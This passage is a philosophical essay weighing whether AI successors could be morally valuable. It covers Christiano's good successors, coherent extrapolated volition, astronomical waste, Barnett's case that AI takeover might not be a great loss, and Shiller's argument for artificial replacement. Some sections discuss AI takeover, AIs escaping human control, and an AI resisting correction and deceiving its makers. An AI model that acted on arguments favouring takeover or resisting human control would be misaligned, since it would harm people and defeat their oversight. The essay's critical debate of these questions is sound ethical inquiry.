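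Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model can run at once, but they might work together more like a hive mind than a nation. It is harder to see why individuality should matter so much. A hive mind that felt joy and wrote music would have much of what he wants to save, and a preference for separate individuals might only reflect what we are used to.

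His other requirements are art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any ambitious machine needs some science, and even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better paperclip machines. But music may be a by-product of how human brains developed, and much art may come from a drive to show off. Intense optimisation for one goal might remove both. This improves on Yudkowsky's argument by separating goods that are useful for almost any goal from those that survive only if someone wants them.

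Alexander thinks that, by default, we won't avoid the problem by merging with AI and bringing our values along. He notes that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but people prefer to hold them. In chess, he adds, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the humans no longer add anything.

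### Christiano's good successors

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks which AIs we should be happy to see inherit the universe. He sees two reasons why it might be good for AIs to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. They might be aligned with us, or they might flourish on their own terms in a way that we are glad about. He spends most of his time on alignment and treats the second possibility as a plausible "plan B".

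Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If we set the value of a future with aligned AI at 1 and the value of extinction at 0, the gamble is worth:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

A good successor therefore has to produce a future more than 90% as good as one with aligned AI. Zero may also be the wrong value to assign to extinction. One reader observed that if valuable alien life could arise elsewhere, a worthless AI that expanded through space might be much worse than humanity destroying itself, because the AI would leave the aliens no room.

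An AI might deserve our concern without being a good successor. Christiano distinguishes between being a moral patient, whose suffering matters in its own right, and having goals whose fulfilment is morally desirable. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with language models, calls these properties moral patienthood and moral desirability. A small child, for example, is a moral patient but is not fit to run a country. Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from arguing that we should care about an AI's welfare to arguing that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

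Christiano thinks that people who trust our "AI descendants" are imagining children, and that it would be just as accurate to imagine corporations. He suggests that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe doing its strange equivalent of maximising profit. In his reply, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that stereotypes influence pessimists too. He thinks many people expect unaligned AI to produce little of value because they picture a paperclip maximiser or something with random preferences. His evidence includes his own Twitter poll, which is a shaky basis for explaining what people believe.

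Christiano also warns that companies may soon be able to make AIs optimised to seem sympathetic. A PepsiCo-like AI might become better than humans at seeming human, and people who doubted its worth would look like moral monsters. He grants that humans can also be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy. But people can be biased towards a machine as well as against it, and neither a charming manner nor a human face is good evidence that something would be a good successor.

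Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He begins with the golden rule. He would help people who could never repay him, because he would want their help if the positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If aligning AI is very difficult, our position towards an unaligned AI may be similar. We have the power because we got here first, and a "good cosmic citizen" might hand control to an alien mind rather than run a serious risk of extinction. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI were drawn from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as ours.

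To get such an AI, he imagines a method that he admits is implausible:

1. Simulate the Earth on a computer.
2. Wait, and restart if necessary, until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation.
3. When this civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, show it the real world and give it control.

Because the simulated people would live inside computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and would have little to fear from ecological disaster. Christiano also expects them to find it easier to align any AI they built, because the AI wouldn't think much faster than they do.

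If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from the people who were simulating it. Christiano thinks this shuffle would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. A civilisation could cheat by accepting a new world while keeping its old one. The simulators should therefore test whether a civilisation is nice, meaning that it would also hand over control to others like itself, and release it only if it passes. If one civilisation in ten is nice, they need about ten attempts, so the project takes ten times the resources.

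Christiano also offers a selfish reason. We might ourselves be a simulated civilisation whose kindness someone is testing. If so, being willing to free others may be how we get out.

The test is difficult to carry out. A civilisation facing our choice would be running its own simulations, and a computer can't perfectly simulate a civilisation that uses as much computing power as the computer has, so the simulators would have to predict the final decision instead of watching it. One reader thought this prediction might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution could also test the aliens under many conditions, and perhaps recruit some of them to explain the others. He calls the plan "completely insane" and offers it to show that good successors are possible, not as a project to carry out.

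Several readers objected that the successors Christiano describes are good only because they share our values. They argued that if we would trust a simulated civilisation with the universe, it must be because we expect it to be more or less friendly, which would mean that the supposedly unaligned AI he considers morally valuable is actually aligned.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Christiano doesn't count the simulated people as aligned because they would pursue their own aims rather than their makers'. But the objection also conflates approving of a being with sharing its values. A birdwatcher can value a nightingale's song without the nightingale valuing birdwatching. Similarly, we could be glad that aliens enjoy something that would bore us. We must judge a successor by our own standards, but we can approve of minds whose standards are very different. Christiano's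 test does require one shared value, a willingness to follow the golden rule. That is far less than the detailed inheritance of human values that Yudkowsky asks for, though a generous civilisation could still fill the universe with something dull.

Christiano was very unsure how much unaligned AIs would achieve on their own terms. If forced to guess, he would have said that their flourishing makes up for about 25% of the expected value we lose by building them, but he thought more reflection might move the figure to zero or above 90%. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, because of its option value. It would let people learn and think more before making an irreversible decision, and they could still choose to fill the universe with other kinds of minds. A critic can object that this leaves the choice to humans, but someone has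 to make it, and an automated PepsiCo might never reflect on it.

### Why observed behaviour is a poor guide

An AI that serves human values has to find out what they are, and the obvious method is to watch what people do. One difficulty is that people's choices don't always fit any consistent ranking. Suppose someone picks A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. If *u* is the value she places on each option, her choices imply:

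*u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A)

No fixed values for the options can satisfy this. An observer can avoid the contradiction by letting each option's value depend on what else is on offer, so that A is worth more beside B than beside C. But some formula of that kind fits any behaviour, even a slip of the hand, so it can describe what the person did without showing what they wanted.

Consistent behaviour can also be a poor guide, because people are often consistently wrong. *Not just for therapy chatbots* argues that human values are still developing, so aligning AI with our current ones may be a mistake. It proposes studying the mental processes that lead to good moral reasoning and leave an agent open to further moral development, though it doesn't claim to identify them fully.

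Learning values from behaviour could be called biased in the strict sense. Many people think cruelty to animals is wrong and still buy meat from factory farms. An AI that inferred our values from our shopping would copy conduct that violates our own standards. It might also learn to change what we want to make its task easier. Both problems are reasons to ask what people would want if they thought about it properly.

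### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Our extrapolated volition is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were "more the people we wished we were". It is coherent where our wishes converge and don't interfere with each other.

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes a proposal in which an AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind, without operating on anyone's brain. It would use the models to estimate how people's wishes would change with more knowledge and time, then act on the wishes they would have in common. The proposal doesn't assume that present values are correct. If an ancient civilisation had fixed its values in a superintelligence, we might all be living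 by them now, and Moret thinks fixing today's values would also be a tragedy.

An AI that follows reflective values, the values people would hold after long reflection, is less vulnerable to the charge of bias than one that promotes human welfare. If favouring humans is a mistake that good arguments can expose, people who thought for long enough should discover it, and the AI would then stop favouring humans. A critic who is confident in those arguments has a reason to like the proposal, but she may doubt that humans would accept them even after long reflection.

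Adrià Moret objects that the process starts only from the wishes of existing humans. The designers have to choose whose wishes to start from, because the AI can't, and Moret thinks it is unjust to leave out animals and possible digital minds. He compares the proposal with two others, in which the AI extrapolates only the wishes of the head of the company that built it, or only the wishes of men. The company head might come to care about everyone equally after enough reflection, but most of us would refuse to rely on that, because the people left out would suffer if he didn't. Moret thinks animals are in the same position, since their interests would count only as far as humans cared about them.

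Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell have both replied, in different forms, that humans would include animals anyway. If animals matter, people who reflected well would want the AI to protect them. Russell adds that human preferences already include some concern for animals, and that building an AI that cares about animals more than humans do is hard to justify.

Moret doesn't think this is safe to assume. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and animals and digital minds are more distant from us than any other humans are. Moret also thinks our record of factory farming should lower our trust in humanity's future reflection, just as we would trust the company head's reflection even less if he had already tortured most of the people outside his company for a trivial pleasure.

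A mistake could cause enormous suffering. If humans spread nature to other planets because they found it beautiful, they would also spread the suffering of wild animals. An AI might run detailed simulations full of minds that feel pain, or build small programs that suffer because suffering is an efficient way to control them. Digital minds are at particular risk because they are easy to copy and it is hard to tell whether they suffer.

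Moret therefore proposes "sentientist" coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being able to feel. New beings are included once they exist. He rejects the simpler rule of serving whoever will exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and attend only to them. Under his rule, the beings already included would foresee this and not want it.

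Yudkowsky worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be strange or violent, since some animals like to hunt. Moret answers that the prey would count as well, and that the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This makes cruelty on a huge scale less likely, but it doesn't show that the future would be good in other ways. If many invertebrates count, humans are already a small minority, and a future that suits the majority might have little room for art or philosophy. It is also hard to say what a squirrel would want if it understood astronomy. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. But a person can begin to reflect by herself, whereas the designers would have to supply most of the squirrel's reasoning, so the conclusions might be the designers' rather than the squirrel's.

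Yudkowsky also argues that starting with humans is fair and simple. Many people don't want animals to have a direct say, and he thinks it would be "jerkish" for programmers to overrule those people. Moret replies that it is at least as jerkish to exclude the animals, who can't object. He adds that excluding animals matters only if it changes what the AI does, and if it does, we can't assume that human reflection would protect them as well as including them would. This is a good answer to anyone who claims both that animals would be safe under the human version and that it is important to keep them out.

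Still, Moret has to persuade humans. If people came to accept his argument on reflection, Yudkowsky's version would lead to something like Moret's. The two proposals would lead to different results if his argument is sound but humans would still reject it, and in that case it is hard to see who would build his version. He concedes that his version may not be the best one to attempt in practice. Opponents might react in ways that leave animals worse off, and an AI that tried to create happy digital minds but misjudged their suffering could do more harm than one that had never tried.

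Digital minds raise a further problem because the people deciding how much their wishes count may also be designing those wishes. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AIs. Moret's proposal doesn't remove this difficulty. If a company trains a conscious machine to want only to serve its owners, counting the machine's wishes may only give the owners' wishes more weight.

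## Whether impartial reasoning favours a human-guided future

Moret asks designers to count every being that can feel. Someone who already does so, without favourites, can still ask whether it matters who runs the future. People who defend friendly AI on impartial grounds usually think it matters enormously, and they borrow much of their reasoning from an argument about settling other galaxies.

### The astronomical waste argument

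Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives go unlived while the universe's resources lie unused. He counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is therefore:

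10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer a second. Bostrom also made a cautious estimate, with no simulated minds and ten billion biological humans around each star, and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second. He assumed these lives would be worth living.

Bostrom thought that total utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though the figures seem to call for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but we can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be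 worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition doesn't mention humans, and the people in his larger estimate are all simulations, so the argument doesn't depend on loyalty to *Homo sapiens*. A reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the value lost if expansion into space fails or is flawed, rather than the value lost through delay, as in Bostrom's title. An AI takeover might not stop the expansion, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to explain what would be flawed about the expansion that followed.

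### Barnett's argument

In 2025 Barnett argued that many people who want to delay AI for the sake of safety skip this step. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. His argument runs as follows:

1. The astronomical waste argument makes extinction uniquely bad because no civilisation follows it, so all future value is lost.
2. A giant asteroid could have this result.
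3. An AI takeover probably wouldn't, because the AIs could build a civilisation of their own and spread through the universe.
4. An impartial utilitarian gives no extra weight to beings because of their species or what they are made of.
5. She therefore needs evidence that the AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one before she treats a takeover like an asteroid.
6. People who argue for delay rarely offer such evidence.

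Barnett concluded that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He accepted that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, for example by arguing that AIs would feel nothing or would cause immense suffering. He also thought human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But every generation dies and another replaces it, and he thought replacement by AIs might not be much worse.

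The third premise is less secure than it looks. One reader of Barnett's earlier work suggested that people who expect disaster wouldn't call the result a civilisation, because they picture a single machine pursuing one goal, like the paperclip maximiser. Under Bostrom's definition, a takeover that left Earth-originating intelligence in charge of the galaxy would still be an existential catastrophe if it drastically curtailed what that intelligence could achieve. Whether it would do so depends on how good the AI's future would be, which is the question Barnett wants people to answer.

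Barnett bases the sixth premise on his own reading and conversations, and even if it is true, it doesn't establish his conclusion. People leave evidence out for many reasons, including the belief that everyone has heard it. One commenter protested that Barnett had heard the arguments hundreds of times, and summarised Yudkowsky's fragility argument, which doesn't appeal to species membership. According to that argument, AIs probably won't care about the same things as humans, so a universe run by them will be worse by our standards.

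Barnett asked whose values the commenter meant, since his own values, those of people now alive and those of humanity across all time often conflict. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to hear how arbitrary it sounds. His question is fair when someone appeals to "human values" without specifying them, but it has less force against someone who names a particular good, such as conscious enjoyment, and predicts that AIs won't pursue it.

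Another objection was that caring about sentient AIs but not about rocks or plants is just as arbitrary as caring only about humans. Barnett replied that utilitarians exclude rocks and plants because they have no wellbeing or preferences. He conceded that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a neutral enough point of view. He isn't a moral realist, and claimed only to describe what a common theory implies. His charge of speciesism therefore applies to people who profess that theory and then make an exception for humans, but not to the commenter who said only that the survival of human civilisation mattered to him.

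Barnett doubts that many people care much about the survival of the species in itself. He imagines two outcomes. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred more years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone lives two hellish years and dies painfully, but new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the outcomes also differ in how well billions of people live. The choice therefore shows that people care about more than the survival of the species, which hardly anyone doubted.

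The commenters also accused Barnett of shifting the burden of proof. One said that Barnett had made a very strong claim, that an AI civilisation would have value comparable to ours, and had given no evidence for it. Barnett answered that the ignorance is symmetrical, since the AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should therefore suspend judgement until we know more. But people who are deciding whether to build these machines have to act on some estimate, even a poor one.

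### The ratio in dispute

Let *r* be the expected value of an AI-run future divided by the expected value of a human-guided one. If we set the human-guided future at 1, the AI-run future is worth *r*, and an empty universe is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of an AI takeover and we leave other disasters aside, the expected value of the future is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *r*

Lowering the chance of takeover by *d* shifts that much probability from an AI-run future to a human-guided one, for an expected gain of *d*(1 − *r*). The table shows this gain for *d* = 0.01, a cut of one percentage point. The last column gives the approximate delay that would cancel the gain, using Bostrom's reasoning and assuming a future of a billion years. The values of *r* are illustrative because nobody has measured it.

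| *r* | Gain from the cut, 0.01 × (1 − *r*) | Delay that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 million years |
| 0.95 | 0.0005 | 500,000 years |
| 1.2 | −0.002 | none, because the cut does harm |

If *r* is 0, a takeover is as bad as the asteroid. If *r* is 0.95, a total utilitarian should value preventing an asteroid strike twenty times as much as preventing an equally likely takeover. If *r* is 1.2, she should prefer the takeover to a human-guided future.

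Even if Barnett showed that an AI civilisation would be 95% as good as ours, a total utilitarian should still accept hundreds of thousands of years of delay to lower the risk by one percentage point (see the last column). A ten-year pause that achieved this would be worthwhile unless *r* was above 0.999999. To defeat the argument for delay on its own terms, Barnett would need to show that *r* is almost exactly 1 or higher, not just that an AI civilisation would be roughly as good as ours. This calculation ignores the cost of delay to people now alive, which is his main reason for opposing a pause.

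### Whether the AIs would be conscious

On many utilitarian views, a future in which nobody feels anything has no value, but Barnett argued in 2024 that unaligned AIs would probably be conscious. His best evidence is that many people consider octopuses conscious, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice in such different nervous systems, it may not be rare. He added that most leading theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a machine could copy. Even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy achieving it. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a man's desire for a luxury watch and a machine's desire for a paperclip if fulfilling either brings satisfaction.

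An alignment researcher replied that octopuses and humans have to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, a problem AIs may not have. Pleasure and pain may have evolved to teach animals as they go. When an AI is trained, a separate procedure usually adjusts it after each attempt, and the AI never receives the score that drives the adjustment. The researcher gave something like this explanation about a 20% chance of being right and called the number made up. Even so, the possible difference is a good reason not to treat the octopus as a close precedent.

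Suppose unaligned AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious, and that their future would be as good as ours if they are and worthless if they aren't. Then *r* is 0.7. For *r* to be 1, the conscious AIs' future would have to be about 1.43 times as good as ours. Barnett thinks it could be, because AIs might have richer experiences than we do or need less energy to produce them. But people with aligned AI could create such minds too, if they wanted to. Barnett also points out that companies would train aligned and unaligned AIs in similar ways, so both kinds would probably be conscious or neither would. The difference between the two futures may therefore depend more on the goals of whoever is in charge than on AIs' capacity for conscious experience.

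### Whether they would want what a utilitarian wants

A total utilitarian wants whoever is in charge to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett observes that few humans want this. Most people would rather preserve wild places than cover them with data centres full of happy digital minds, and they tend to have fewer children as they get richer. AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so he expects them to pick up our moral concepts even if their preferences differ from ours. They might lack our reluctance to disturb nature and be more utilitarian than we are.

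Unaligned AIs might also lack whatever makes some humans utilitarian. The alignment researcher thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and saw no particular reason to expect empathy in an unaligned AI. An AI that doesn't care about happiness wouldn't serve utilitarian goals just because it was willing to pave over a forest.

The same critic offered a toy model in which there are a million different values that someone could hold using our moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of these, including utilitarianism. An aligned AI that serves all human values equally gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million gives it an average weight of 1/1,000,000. If nothing else counted, *r* would be 0.001.

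Barnett questioned the random draw. He thinks all kinds of minds might arrive at the simple idea of creating many good experiences, much as different civilisations built pyramids. He also asked whether the critic would worry about the next generation of humans, whose values will differ from ours too. Utilitarianism barely existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, so human culture doesn't reliably preserve it. The critic admitted some worry but expected to have far more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

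The toy model shows that anyone with unusual values, including an impartial utilitarian, has a reason to keep the population that already includes people like them. But the size of the advantage comes entirely from the assumption that AI values are random, and companies don't choose training data at random. Barnett has given good reasons to think that *r* is much higher than 0.001, but not that it is close to 1.

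### What people would do with aligned AI

Even if people succeed in aligning AI, Barnett doesn't expect them to use it for a grand moral purpose. He thinks its main effect will be to make its owners much richer, and that they will spend the money much as people do now. He cites 2019 figures showing that American households devoted only 3.1% of their spending to gifts and charity. We are many times richer than our ancestors, but he sees no sign that this has made us exceptionally altruistic. He also doubts that many customers would choose an AI that worked for all sentient beings over one that worked for them. If people in a human-guided future would mostly spend their wealth on themselves, it is less obvious why an AI-run future would be worse.

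Barnett's critics answered that even a small amount of altruism could matter more than all the shopping. Suppose that ordinary consumption produces one unit of value per unit of resources, but resources that people deliberately spend on creating good lives produce 100. A civilisation that spends 3% of its resources in this way produces:

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.97

A civilisation of AIs that only consume produces 1, so *r* is about 0.25. The figure of 100 is invented, but the example shows why the 3.1% is less damning than it sounds. Barnett would therefore need to argue that unaligned AIs would be about as altruistic as we are.

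The altruists' share might also grow. One critic imagined a future in which 90% of people, weighted by wealth, care mainly about status and 10% care about doing as much good as possible. The status-seekers bid up the price of land on Earth and the best-looking stars. They have little use for vast amounts of computing power, so the altruists can buy it cheaply and use it to run happy minds. This argument assumes that computing power never becomes a status symbol.

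Barnett replied that an AI that gives itself intense pleasure adds as much to total happiness as one that gives the same pleasure to someone else. He is right about each experience, but an altruist has a reason to create more happy beings and a selfish person usually doesn't. Ten billion people, however happy, would be a tiny population for a supercluster. Barnett also used population size to argue against alignment. If aligned AI leaves the universe to a small number of very rich humans, a much larger population of poorer AIs might have more total wellbeing. The critic doubted that such a population would exist, or that current training would give AIs preferences about their own experiences.

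The same critic guessed that a future guided by other humans would have between a fifth and a twentieth of the value of one guided by the critic's own considered views, and that a future run by unaligned AIs would have between a twentieth and a hundredth. Dividing the AI figure by the human figure at each end of these ranges puts *r* between 0.2 and 0.25. The critic explicitly judged value by what they would endorse after long reflection, so a strict utilitarian or another human might get a different number.

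### Whether there would be more suffering

Barnett thinks a human-guided future could contain a lot of suffering. If AIs that can suffer turned out to be more productive or cheaper to train, he expects many owners would accept the suffering, as meat-eaters accept factory farming. He therefore thinks alignment could do more harm than good. The danger is real but not specific to aligned AI. One of his readers pointed out that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent minds in general, in which case an AI civilisation could also have many anxious workers.

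Others think an AI-run future would probably be worse than an empty universe. A participant in a related discussion gave it a negative expected value, partly because he puts extra weight on suffering. If *r* were −0.5, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point would gain 0.015, more than the gain from an equal cut in the risk of an empty universe.

The ratio becomes misleading if the human-guided future is also bad on balance. Suppose it is worth −1 and the AI-run future −2. Dividing the second by the first gives *r* = 2, which wrongly implies that the AI-run future is twice as good. Subtraction is a better comparison for anyone who takes this possibility seriously. Preventing a takeover would then gain 0.01 × (−1 − (−2)) = 0.01, even though both futures are bad.

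### Which AIs, and which humans

Barnett and his critics disagree partly because they use the word "unaligned" differently. Barnett means AIs that don't share people's exact preferences but get along with them, like employees who would rather be somewhere else. He expects companies to train AIs to be kind and helpful even if every alignment researcher resigned, because customers want that. His critics mean an AI that has taken over the world. In the formula, *d* is the reduction in the chance of takeover, so *r* has to be the value of a future run by the kind of AI that takes over.

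Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that today's AIs live up to human moral standards better than humans do, because their makers reward good behaviour far more consistently than evolution or upbringing did. But an AI that took over would have ignored norms against deception and resisted correction. This would be evidence that its training had failed, and that its makers had probably also failed to give it the values they wanted. According to the essay, there is some chance that such an AI would have values so alien that it would create nothing worthwhile, and this is less likely with a human.

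The same reasoning counts against humans who seize power. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* also points out that a person who would take over the world is probably much worse than the average person. A future under a dictator with obedient AIs could be worse than one under a fairly decent AI that nobody controls. A reader of that piece wasn't confident that the United States government controlling the world would turn out well either, and found it embarrassing how little thought people had given to the question. So *r* depends on the alternative to AI rule, and is lower if that is a free society that can change its mind than if it is a tyranny. An impartial defender of friendly AI therefore has to care who controls the AI.

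### Designing our own replacements

Barnett argues only that replacement by AIs might not be a great loss. Eight years earlier, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should arrange it ourselves. He assumed that people will one day be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait they like, including the capacity to fall in love or enjoy a mathematical proof, and that it would be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing.

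Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He supports it by comparing it to a more familiar rule, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when this harms future generations far more than it benefits us. Most people accept this rule for climate change, although our energy policies also affect who will be born. The people who suffer in a hotter world might never have existed under a different policy, so the policy hasn't made them worse off. The rule must therefore be about choosing between better and worse futures. Shiller sees no good reason to accept that we shouldn't choose a worse future but deny that we should choose a better one.

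He then argues that human lives are far from ideal and use land, energy and materials that could support better artificial ones. He thinks that once we can design such lives, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to our successors. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being much smaller than the last. He says replacement would be the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't say that anyone has a duty to stop having children.

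Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are good for a creature, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of cancer and bad temper. Others would rather improve humans, but he answers that designing a new mind is probably easier than improving an existing one, and that even improved humans would need a lot of food and space. Others say that humans add to the diversity of the world. He thinks artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and allows that a small number of humans could remain.

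That last concession weakens the case for extinction, especially when combined with Bostrom's figures. Shiller's argument is about the resources of one crowded planet. A civilisation that could settle 10¹³ stars could leave one to humans and give up only a ten-trillionth of its resources. If his assumptions hold, Shiller may have shown that most future minds should be artificial, but this gives us little reason to end the human species.

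The argument also doesn't support indifference to an AI takeover. Shiller's successors are good because people chose their character, so he has in effect assumed that *r* is above 1 for AIs made to a good design. That assumption doesn't cover an AI with goals nobody intended. His plan requires precise control over what artificial minds are like, and much alignment research is an attempt to gain that control. Shiller acknowledges that sceptics may take the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

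### If nobody knows the ratio

Someone who has no idea what *r* is can't claim that an AI takeover would be as bad as an asteroid, which requires *r* to be 0, or that preventing a takeover is morally neutral, which requires *r* to be 1. Barnett concluded more cautiously in 2024 that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. The alignment researcher agreed that it might even be negative, but thought the arguments on the whole favoured alignment.

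When we don't know which future is better, treating the two symmetrically can give contradictory estimates of their relative value. Suppose the AI-run future is equally likely to be ten times as good as the human one or a tenth as good. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, which seems to favour the AIs overwhelmingly. But the human future is then equally likely to be a tenth as good as the AI-run one or ten times as good, so the average is again 5.05, which seems to favour humans just as strongly. The results conflict because the first average measures value in units of the human future and the second in units of the AI-run one. To estimate *r* properly, we have to put both futures on one scale, take the expected value of each, and only then divide.

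When we do that, the possibility of a worthless AI future greatly reduces *r*. If there is an even chance that the AIs would create nothing of value, *r* reaches 1 only if their future would otherwise be twice as good as ours. Human futures can also be worthless, but we already know that humans are conscious and that some of them care about the wellbeing of others. This seems a good reason to put *r* below 1, but we can't infer from it how far below. A well-informed person with different views about consciousness could reasonably disagree.

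Some conclusions hold whether or not impartial reasoning favours a human-guided future. Preventing asteroid strikes and other disasters that leave no successors is as valuable as Bostrom said. Aligned AI would still be good for the people alive when it arrives, which is why Barnett supports alignment research despite his doubts. Trying to raise *r* is also worthwhile. If *p* is the chance of a takeover, improving the AI-run future by an amount *e* adds *p* × *e* to the expected value of the future, whatever the initial value of *r*. With a 10% chance of takeover, raising *r* by 0.1 adds 0.01, as much as cutting the risk of an empty universe by one percentage point. Developers could try this by training AIs to care about the suffering of others, so that some of this concern might survive even if the AIs escaped human control.

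## Whether loyalty to humanity needs an impartial justification

Someone who wants humans to keep control of the future because they are her own kind may not care what *r* is. If you proved that an AI civilisation would contain ten times as much happiness as a human one, she could answer that it still wouldn't be ours. Critics say that a racist could give the same answer. Her defenders say that she needs no further reason, or that her reason has nothing to do with adding up wellbeing.

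### Singer's comparison with racism

The philosopher Peter Singer made the comparison with racism famous by asking, in *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), what people mean when they say all humans are equal. He points out that they can't mean equal in ability, since humans differ in intelligence, strength and kindness. He also refuses to rely on the claim that races and sexes have the same abilities on average. That claim would be no use against someone who wanted to put the interests of people with IQs above 100 ahead of everyone else's, and it would make the case against racism depend on future research. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about weighing people's interests impartially.

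Because the rule doesn't depend on ability, Singer sees no reason to apply it only to humans. It covers any being that can suffer or enjoy things, since a being that can do neither has no interests to weigh. Kicking a stone along the road does it no harm, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Giving interests equal weight doesn't require treating every being the same way, and Singer thinks it would be nonsense to give pigs the vote. He asks whether a scientist would experiment on an orphaned human infant instead of an adult ape that is more aware of what is happening to it. If the scientist refuses, Singer thinks he is guilty of speciesism, favouring his own species as a racist favours his own race.

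Singer was writing about animals, but his argument also applies to machines. A machine that can't feel has no interests, like the stone. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay about utilitarians at AI companies, reports Singer's view that a sentient AI would need a moral status at least like that of animals, and perhaps closer to that of most humans. A person can accept all this and still want friendly AI. If she fears that an unfriendly one would kill eight billion people, she is giving their interests no more than ordinary weight. Singer's argument is an objection only to someone who would still favour humans when the competing interests were greater.

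### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that critics of speciesism misunderstand it. In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), he denies that there is a scheme of things in which humans could be important or unimportant. People once believed that humans had a definite importance in such a scheme, usually because God took a special interest in them. Williams thinks that someone who looks at the night sky and feels that human life is trivial is as confused as someone who feels that it is splendid, because both judge it by a standard that doesn't exist. People who favour humans may mean only that humans are more important to us, rather than important in some absolute sense, and Williams finds this unsurprising.

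A critic can reply that "she's human" then means only "she's one of us", and that "he's white" means the same to a racist. Williams answers that racists rarely gave that as their only reason. When they had to justify themselves, they invented claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed. "She's human" seems to be a sufficient reason without any such claim. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking whether they are rational.

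The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is accidental, since a racist could drop the excuses. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice and never claimed the difference proved that one of them was acceptable. This reading of Williams is accurate, but it leaves him without an answer to a racist who makes no excuses.

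Williams also asks the critics why self-awareness and rationality, which Singer thinks make killing more serious, should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count for the same reason. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the critic is again relying on cosmic importance. Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters, and utilitarians often explain this by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams replies that anyone who took in all the world's pain, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. But this is a problem only for an observer who ignores pleasure.

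Some teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, make a simpler objection. A person who judges that humans are no more important than other beings is also judging from a human point of view, and doesn't need a cosmic one. Grau accepts much of this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience but not humanity as such, except that her values have no firmer foundation than his. Williams has therefore shown that someone loyal to humanity need not be mistaken about the universe, but not that someone who rejects that loyalty is mistaken about it.

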